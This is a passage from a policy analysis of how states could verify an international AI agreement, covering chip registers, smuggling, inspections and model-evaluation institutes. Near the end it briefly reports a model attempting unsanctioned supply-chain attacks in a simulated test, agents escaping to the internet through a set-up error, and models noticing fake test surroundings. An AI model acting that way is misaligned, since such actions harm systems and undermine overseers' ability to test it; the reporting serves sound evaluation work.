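Some operators already keep suitable records. The US government approves certain data centres in advance to receive controlled chips, and in return their operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that general US export record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

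An authority can check operators' figures against customs data, but recorded chip imports can be badly misleading. In 2023 the United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips, out of world exports of about $800 billion, although it uses roughly a quarter of the world's chips (AEI, *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, 2025). Most of the rest presumably arrive inside servers, phones and cars, which customs officers record under other headings. An authority would do better to examine server imports and ask manufacturers for shipment lists with serial numbers.

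Electricity records are another way to check a declaration. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, so a steady load of that size at an undeclared address is worth asking about. It may have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point to 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, and smelters and paper mills also run around the clock.

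Finally, the state has to report changes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit its register, and requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within the country. A country with six data centres could probably meet the 120-day deadline, but the United States, with millions of chips, might struggle. Mistakes in its first register would carry over into later ones. Registers would need frequent updates in any case. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so an annual declaration would be badly out of date well before the next.

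### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors use a simple identity to test whether a plant's records hold together. For chips it would be:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = chips unaccounted for

The closing stock has to come from a fresh physical count. If the authority calculated it from the other three figures, the discrepancy would always be zero.

Take the country with six large data centres and an eight-person authority. Suppose it has 200,000 chips of one type on 1 January. During the year 60,000 arrive, and 8,000 leave because their owners export them, return them to the manufacturer or scrap them. The country should now have 252,000, but the December count finds 248,800:

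200,000 + 60,000 − 8,000 − 248,800 = 3,200

The 3,200 chips may not be missing at all. A shipment may have been on a lorry on the day of the count, or a clerk may have entered a server with eight chips as one item. Suppose the typical error is 1,000 chips in each of the two stock counts, 1,500 in arrivals and 300 in departures. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares:

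√(1,000² + 1,000² + 1,500² + 300²) ≈ 2,100

The gap is about one and a half times that. Honest mistakes would produce a shortfall at least this large about one year in 16, so the gap justifies some questions but hardly an accusation.

The same shortfall four years running would be much harder to explain away. The total gap would be 12,800 chips, while the typical error would grow only to about 3,400, because each December count is also the next January's opening figure and its error drops out of the sum. Random mistakes would almost never produce a gap nearly four times the typical error, but it could arise from a repeated mistake, such as one operator always forgetting to record its scrapped chips, because those errors add up each year.

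Breakdowns could account for part of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the example country would replace about 1,100 chips a year. If operators recorded the new chips but not the discarded ones, this would account for a third of the shortfall. But the rate is based on only about five replacements a year and could be quite different in other data centres.

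Chips have serial numbers, which gives chip accountants a large advantage over nuclear accountants. They can compare two lists instead of two totals, so if 3,200 chips are unaccounted for, they can identify each one and its last known location and owner. They should also balance each type of chip separately. Otherwise an operator could swap new chips for the same number of old ones without changing the total.

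The identity still balances if chips never enter the books or if the closing count is false. Inspections can detect a false count, and so can a cheaper method that Avellar and Grunewald propose for American export controls. The authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office. If 3,200 of 252,000 registered chips were gone, 235 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9873^235 ≈ 0.95). Avellar and Grunewald suggest American embassies and consulates as the delivery points, but a treaty would presumably have to use neutral sites instead.

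### How large a gap matters

Whether 3,200 missing chips are a danger depends on what someone could train with them. At the 40% use of capacity assumed earlier, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That training run would take 96 days on 30,000 chips but almost two and a half years on 3,200, by which time the model would probably be far behind the frontier. However, 3,200 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A gap of that size could therefore matter much more under an agreement with a lower threshold.

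The table gives the number of chips that could complete a run in 96 days. The last column assumes a newer chip with 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the average for the TPUs mentioned above.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100 chip-days | H100s needed | Newer chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 300 | 120 |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 30,000 | 12,000 |
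| 5 × 10^26 | 14.5 million | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 72 million | 750,000 | 300,000 |

If a treaty sets its tolerance as a number of chips, that tolerance will become too generous as chips improve. Setting it in H100-equivalents would be safer.

The row for 5 × 10^26 FLOP matches xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest training run known by mid-2026. The biggest runs of 2026 may well be larger, since developers often do not disclose their compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the last row assumes one more year of growth at that pace. A violator would then need to hide hundreds of thousands of chips to match the frontier, but would need fewer chips each year to pass a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

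Training for longer also reduces the number of chips needed. About 7,900 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year. Long runs are not unusual, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to increases in run length.

### Where the chips are

By Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is still growing. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. It also says that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, because many of them are weaker models. (The report wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, so its details deserve some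 caution.)

This concentration makes a regime simpler to negotiate, because two countries hold most of what it would count, but it also means the largest holder must count most accurately. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of them are in the United States, an American declaration that undercounted them by 0.2% would omit about 29,000, nearly enough for the 96-day run. The same percentage error in the example country's declaration would omit about 500.

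Counting chips by location gives a different result from counting them by owner. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Some of their chips are in other countries, which would have to declare machines whose owner, and perhaps whose user, is on another continent.

Public inventories are far from complete. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15%. Its researchers were looking only for very large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Even so, outsiders evidently learn who bought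 chips more easily than where the chips are, so a declaration would add the most information by giving locations.

Figures for China are even less reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### Chips that leave the books in third countries

Smugglers have evaded American restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, and their success is the best available test of how well governments can keep track of chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Even the lowest figure is almost ten times the number in the 96-day example.

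The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI made two estimates, one from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from evidence about sales inside China. Each smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the estimates should roughly agree, and they overlap substantially. The median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's compute, bringing its total to around 2 million H100-equivalents. Ownership records attribute only 1.12 million to China, so a declaration based on recorded purchases could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

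Reconciling trade records can reveal possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) presents this gap as possible evidence of smuggling. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how countries treat goods that pass through several ports, but $3.2 billion is a large gap to explain that way. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the difference would pay for 80,000 chips.

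Fortune (2025) reported in March that the US government had asked the Malaysian government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering Malaysia, and that the Malaysian trade minister had formed a task force to tighten the rules.

The ownership of large importers can also be hard to trace. According to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, the Singapore company Megaspeed is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS calls the company's ownership opaque and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That does not establish that Megaspeed diverted anything, but an authority that could not identify a buyer's owners would have trouble filling in the ownership column.

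In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account, the indictment alleges that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. Matching serial numbers is therefore a weak way to detect fraud unless someone also checks that the machines work, though it is a good way to find bookkeeping errors.

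The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, has too few resources to check many end users itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they do not expect the $450 million requested for 2027 to close the gap. Chips can pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and then one of many small resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every sale. They suggest using accredited private auditors and software that reads shipping documents. Most members of a regime would have much smaller agencies and would need such help even more.

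### What existing hardware can verify

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Five need no consent from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two rely on chips that report their own location or activity. The list shows whose cooperation each method needs but is less clear about which methods would work soon. Three longer surveys have since examined that question.

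| Task | Possible with existing hardware | Needs new hardware or more research |
|---|---|---|
| Count declared chips | Visits, serial numbers and cameras | Little |
| Confirm a chip's location from afar | A rough check on some chips | Protection against tampering |
| Check what declared chips compute | Staff interviews, whistleblowers and security features on some chips | Network monitors, sensors and trusted data centres |
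| Find undeclared chips | Satellites, trade and power records, intelligence | Better detection of small sites |

Scher and Thiergart think states could start counting chips by inspection immediately. Locating them remotely takes more work. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be less than about 500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a government that tried to extract it. The method may be good enough for ordinary smuggling, and it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of under $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing its own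 version. The method can't be used to track chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart propose also accounting for how chips spend their time. A data centre would log what its chips did, verifiers would check a sample of the logs by rerunning some of the work, and the operator would show that too little chip time was left unexplained for a forbidden run. With 30,000 chips and the 10^26 threshold, an operator who accounted for 90% of a year's chip time would leave about 1.1 million chip-days unexplained, well short of the 2.9 million needed. The hard part is getting both sides to trust the computers that repeat the work.

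*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could begin with relatively little preparation, though their effectiveness is uncertain. The other three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. States could add some versions of the external devices to chips they already have. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around all three technical layers until research progresses substantially.

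Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data secret during a computation and can help prove what code ran. Alternatively, they think developers might build and install new monitoring equipment on the network in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take years to spread, and rival states would find it very hard to check them for hidden functions.

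An estimate of several months looks optimistic. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one device of this general kind, not counting the time needed to fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still offers only a schematic design for a network monitor, and it explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work.

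Undeclared chips are probably a harder problem than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips a regime knows about, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. Satellites can usually pick out a site of 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit into a shipping container. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not think other states could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state were trying to hide it.

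If a regime tracked every new chip from the factory, it would need to search each member state for hidden chips only once, when that state joins. Other members therefore have the most reason to examine a state's first declaration, although they have the fewest earlier records to compare it with.

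## Receiving inspectors and checking other states

Other members may not believe a country's register of its chips, even if it is complete. Outsiders have to visit the sites, compare them with the register and decide whether any difference matters. Each member therefore has to receive inspectors at home and help judge what inspectors find in other countries.

No known treaty has yet sent inspectors into a data centre, so the evidence on how to do it comes mainly from nuclear and chemical inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Nuclear inspections have the same problem. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 places, an average of two or three at each.

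### What the host must arrange

The host first has to agree on who may come. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and most states accept them by not objecting. If a state keeps refusing, the agency's governing board can take up the matter. In its *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities*, the IAEA (2014) advises states to settle in advance what ministries and operators will each do during a visit.

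Inspectors also need to know the building. The IAEA starts examining a nuclear plant's design before builders pour the concrete, because finished walls hide a lot. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks on data centres, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. A host state would have to collect the plans from operators early enough for these checks to be useful.

States normally get 24 hours' notice of visits under the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site for another reason. The guide describes some ordinary obstacles. At one closed nuclear power station, notice arrived near the end of the working day, after the staff had gone home. On some large sites, an outside company controls access to certain buildings. Data centres have a similar problem, since tenants often keep their machines in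 locked cages that the landlord cannot open. Several states have found gaps in their preparations by holding mock inspections.

During the visit, the host escorts the inspectors and gives them access to the agreed records and equipment. It can also protect unrelated secrets through managed access, a set of agreed limits that must not stop inspectors from doing what they came to do. At one nuclear site, security staff accompanied the inspectors and reviewed their photographs with them. At others, inspectors follow a set route past sensitive equipment.

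Equipment can do some of the monitoring between inspectors' visits. Scher and Thiergart think that the fences and cameras data centres already have would probably be enough to detect chips leaving, if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors would more likely install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further and require continuous verification at declared sites, with more automation and less physical access for foreigners at the most sensitive ones. It cites American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without government inspectors present, as a precedent for watching private businesses this closely.

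### One data-centre inspection, from notice to conclusion

Suppose a member's satellite images show heavy cooling equipment on a warehouse in another country. The member's analysts think the building could hold 10,000 H100s, and it is not on the host's register. The member asks for a challenge inspection, a visit to a site where one state suspects another of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets a timetable for such visits, and an AI treaty could adapt that timetable.

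| Stage | Time limit for an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| Host learns which site inspectors will visit | At least 12 hours before they reach the country |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after that, unless the host agrees to extend it |
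| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to its base |
| Draft and final reports | 20 and 30 days after the inspection |

The request for an inspection gives the site's coordinates and the reasons for suspicion. Under the chemical convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. *Article X*, a draft AI treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, instead requires a majority of the council to vote in favour, which would make it easier for a powerful state to protect an ally. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

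The two sides may spend days negotiating the site's boundary and what inspectors can see. The convention requires access to declared industrial plants within about 27 hours of the team's arrival, but the operator of an undeclared warehouse could have five days from first notice before inspectors enter. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. Ten thousand H100s in their servers weigh about 160 tonnes, perhaps ten lorryloads. Removing them in a day would take a large crew and leave empty racks and cooling pipes behind. Removing a few hundred chips would be easier, especially as the convention exempts departing staff and their private cars from searches.

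*Article X* would suit chips better. It requires access within 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But files can be deleted much faster than that, so inspectors are more likely to find hardware than to establish what it computed last month.

Before going in, the team hears a briefing on the layout and writes a plan naming the areas it wants to see. Inside a data centre, it would count racks, check a sample of serial numbers, trace cables between rooms, read power meters and interview staff. Some of the convention's protective measures would not suit a data centre. The host may log off computers and cover them, which hardly hinders a chemical inspector, but AI inspectors would be there to check the computers. Under an AI version, the host could hide screens and customer data but leave chips, cables and meters visible.

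The host may also limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If they can choose 10 of 40 rooms, they have a 96% chance of finding a violation spread across 10 rooms, but only a 25% chance if it is confined to one. When the host withholds full access to a space, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the space contains no violation, for example by letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

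Suppose the team finds 9,000 unregistered chips. The operator apologises and says the chips only ran finished models for customers, but its logs go back just two weeks. The inspectors report these facts and how well the host cooperated. The members then have to interpret the findings.

A government could start by stating its suspicion as a probability. If it put the chance of a forbidden training run at 10% before seeing the logs, and thinks a violator is four times as likely as a careless operator to produce such short logs, the chance rises to about 31% (odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9). That would justify asking for customer records and a second visit, but hardly sanctions. Another government could reasonably choose different numbers.

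This judgment is partly political, as the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 showed. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

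Under the convention's timetable, the final report could arrive 39 days after first notice, but 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to suspend suspect computing while members consider the evidence.

### Inspectors from rival states or an international body

For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors from a rival state have strong reasons to look hard, and their own government will believe them, but they also have strong reasons to spy. An international body can offer more neutral findings, but both sides have to trust its staff.

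In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined whether past treaties had members inspect each other, created their own inspectorate or used an existing organisation. They drew on a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) and sorted 99 verification mechanisms, meaning individual arrangements for checking compliance, from agreements dated 1959 to 2015. They count 33 treaties in this sample, whereas Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 31 for what appears to be the same set of mechanisms.

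| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms (61) | Multilateral mechanisms (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Members inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| Institution, new or existing | 3 (4.9%) | 18 (47.4%) |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe these as percentages of treaties, but the second team's breakdown shows they are percentages of mechanisms. A treaty with ten mechanisms counts ten times, so a few detailed agreements between Washington and Moscow could account for much of the bilateral column.

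Multilateral regimes have a practical reason to use a single inspectorate. If 30 states all inspected each other, they would need 870 one-way arrangements, while an inspectorate would need 30. In the sample, institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

The counts record what treaties provide for, which may differ from what happened, so they cannot show whether either kind of inspector caught cheats. For example, Chennery and colleagues find that institutions handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but no member of the chemical weapons treaty had requested such an inspection by 2021, 24 years after the treaty took effect. The counts also leave out negotiations that collapsed over inspection. They do not establish that a multilateral treaty works better with institutional inspectors,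 since about half the multilateral mechanisms did without them.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same centre, supports using inspectors from rival states. It scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. The top three were START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54), all nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, with IAEA inspectors, came fourth at 49. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had the incentive and the means to demand strong checks. The scores are rough. The team chose the weights itself, and the Biological Weapons Convention gets 19 points despite having no verification protocol.

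The two teams that studied inspectors also give different advice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new AI inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and uses visits to follow up anomalies. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments and build the institution more slowly. The second approach looks more realistic for the United States and China, but it would leave out most other states.

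As a compromise, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an international team inspect, without nationals of the accusing or accused state, and lets the accuser send an observer. In a dispute between Washington and Beijing, the inspectors would have to come from other countries, so smaller members could make a valuable contribution by supplying them. Recruiting them could be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection teams might need such engineers to judge a training run, though not to count chips.

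### Combining inspections with other evidence

The IAEA judges a state using three kinds of information, according to Krawec, who looked for AI equivalents of the agency's tools in a 2026 conference paper. The first is what the state reports about itself. The second is what the agency collects, mostly through inspections. The third includes news, scientific papers, the agency's databases and what other states volunteer. Analysts compare all three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

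Comparing streams of information can reveal problems that each would miss on its own. For example, if a state declares 20,000 chips and inspectors count 20,000, but shipping records show that 26,000 were delivered, the other 6,000 need an explanation.

The agency's open-source database is the most transferable of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail. Software gathers relevant news, research and company announcements twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. Researchers could build an AI version without any state's permission, so Krawec rates its feasibility as high. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as medium, because AI developers already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to release more, and rates the itemised hardware list discussed earlier as low. These ratings are one researcher's judgment,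 and ease of adoption is a poor guide to usefulness. A public database, for example, will mostly contain what companies and governments are willing to reveal.

States with national technical means can look for activity that other states have not declared. Infrared satellite images may show heat from an undeclared data centre, though Baker and colleagues expect them to work poorly for sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. Harack and colleagues think such methods can broadly show what another state is doing, such as investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute.

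Some treaties protect this kind of monitoring by forbidding members to interfere with it. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty are both multilateral and contain such a clause. A multilateral AI treaty with one would therefore not be novel, contrary to the conclusion of Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who found ten such clauses, all in bilateral treaties. *Article X* also includes one, along with a ban on deliberate concealment. Under it, a division of the treaty's international agency would receive the intelligence that members choose to share.

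### The trade-off between transparency and security

A state that is not cheating may still have reasons to refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections thorough enough to reveal a violation may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war or an arms race. An agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough to detect violations without endangering the security of the inspected state.

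Their model makes this precise. In each period, a state that arms secretly succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes obvious. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the reward the state would lose if exposed, G is what it would gain from successful arming compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the agreement needs a detection rate of at least 22% if λ is 0.1 and 63% if λ is 0.2. The quicker a secret programme can succeed, the more closely others must watch, so an AI agreement would be harder to sustain if a decisive training run takes only weeks.

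More monitoring also gives the watching state a greater advantage if it attacks or races ahead, so the watched state will refuse monitoring beyond some level. If the monitoring it will accept can't achieve the detection rate the agreement needs, no deal is possible.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that service because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam could reasonably fear the inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

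The INF Treaty shows one way to check compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty limited access and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to test their theory, and other causes mattered in each, but the evidence that governments worried about this trade-off is strong.

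For commercial data centres, the trade-off looks fairly mild if inspectors only count chips. The buildings are large, civilian firms own most of them, and rivals can already see many from space. Checking what the chips compute is more dangerous. Daley notes that one cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military. Monitors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. At military sites, the trade-off may well rule out inspections. The Iran deal covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran reportedly tested explosives.

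Designers of AI verification systems want something like the INF sensor. In the system described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, confidential data would never leave the data centre, and inspectors would check the wiring and installation of monitoring devices without examining the insides of chips. This is still a proposal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to levels that proved manageable in nuclear arms control, if researchers develop affordable ways to check hardware while protecting secrets. Meanwhile, states could run the limited trials suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which would cover only the largest clusters and protect trade secrets.

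### When a leading state gains from mutual warning

The leading state needs a reason to join even a safe inspection system. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a threshold. They could keep developing AI, but neither could surprise the other.

The leader gains from this if it expects both sides to continue development and does not think a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. The danger of a costly emergency response to a surprise must also outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If the leader instead believes a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive, advance warning mainly helps its rival catch up. A state that is behind would welcome the agreement in either case.

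Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that the first situation is plausible. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, but it is still uncertain how long its lead in capability will last. An American government that is unsure about this has more reason to accept mutual warning than one that expects to win outright.

Better monitoring may not make agreement easier. AI tools that detect forbidden training runs can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including records collected years earlier. The inspected state may respond by sharing less, which leaves its rival with more doubt and encourages it to demand more. Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what the systems collected and kept. It is unknown whether this can work against a hostile government.

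### States without satellites or intelligence services

Most members will have no spy satellites and little foreign intelligence, so they will depend on the international inspectorate, on allies, and on sources open to anyone, such as commercial satellite images and shipping records. Whistleblowers can help too, and *Article X* would require members to protect them and offer them asylum.

Relying on an ally's intelligence is risky. According to Coe and Vaynman, the American conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. A government without its own sources should at least ask which claims rest on direct evidence and whether the inspectorate has confirmed them. It may also hesitate to accuse a state with powerful allies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically,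 so that no member has to accuse another.

Small states can do some checking themselves. A state whose ports handle shipments of servers can compare its customs records with other members' declarations. The eight-person authority described earlier could also follow public reports on a few countries, if its analysts needed no more time than the IAEA's do.

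## Testing AI models to a standard other states accept

Chip counts and inspections can show how large a model a developer could have trained, but not what the model can do. Somebody has to test the model to find that out, and the other members of the regime have to believe the result. Governments have more practice at testing models than at inspecting data centres. NAAIMES, the network of government evaluation institutes, has run three joint tests since 2024, which are the best evidence on how easily two governments can get the same result when they test the same model.

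### What an evaluation institute needs

An institute needs engineers to build and run tests, and specialists who can judge, for example, whether a model's advice on breaking into a network would work. It also needs people who can read the languages the public will use with the model.

Testing takes far less compute than training. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, consists of 405 billion numbers, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so an institute would need at least 11 of them, or in practice two servers of eight. To test a model that stays on its developer's machines, the institute needs no AI chips and pays for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model processes. The hacking benchmark Cybench has 40 tasks. In 2025, NAAIMES allowed 10 attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A full run with those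 settings takes up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Repeating the run for every model, setting and language multiplies the cost, but a small government could still afford it.

Access is harder to get. Developers fit their public models with filters that block dangerous requests, so anyone testing the public version measures the filters along with the model. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it tested the OpenAI model before public release with the filters for cyberattacks switched off, so that it could see what the model would attempt.

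An institute that switches a model's filters off needs to test it somewhere it can do no damage. According to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*, a set-up mistake at Irregular, an outside testing company, let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. For GPT-6 Astra, the British institute avoided this danger by having other language models simulate the whole scenario, so that no action touched a real computer. The drawback is that a model may notice that its surroundings are fake.

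The institute also needs questions that the model has not seen in training, so it cannot rely on public test sets alone. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to get evaluations developed: by the government itself, the government with contractors, independent groups on grants, or AI companies. A small state could use grants or contracts for most of its test sets, but it would still need someone who could judge the quality of the work.

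### Staff and budgets

Reliable public figures are scarce, and some are old. In the table, a dash means that no dependable figure is available.

| Institute | Funding | Staff and organisation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million at its founding in 2023 | Part of the science ministry |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Part of the industry ministry |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | – |
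| Japan | – | About 23 staff |
| France | – | Four existing public bodies working together |
| Kenya | – | – |

The Canadian figure comes from a copy of the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, and the figures for Britain, Singapore and Japan come from an unsigned briefing, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*. These sources are only good enough to give a sense of scale. Canada's budget is roughly US$7 million a year. At the frontier-company salaries mentioned earlier, that would pay for 14 senior engineers at the bottom of the range or two at the top.

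France has economised by forming its institute from existing bodies. The members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). LNE alone brings more than 15 years' experience and over 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. But Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* notes that the institute has no legal personality, so presumably one of the four members has to sign any contract for access to a model.

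Kenya has the weakest financial base of the six. Most of its AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). An institute funded the same way might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed a donor. Kenya also has no dedicated AI law, only a data protection act from 2019, so it has no obvious way to make a foreign developer hand over a model. It has nevertheless done substantive work in the joint tests.

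### From a question to a reported result

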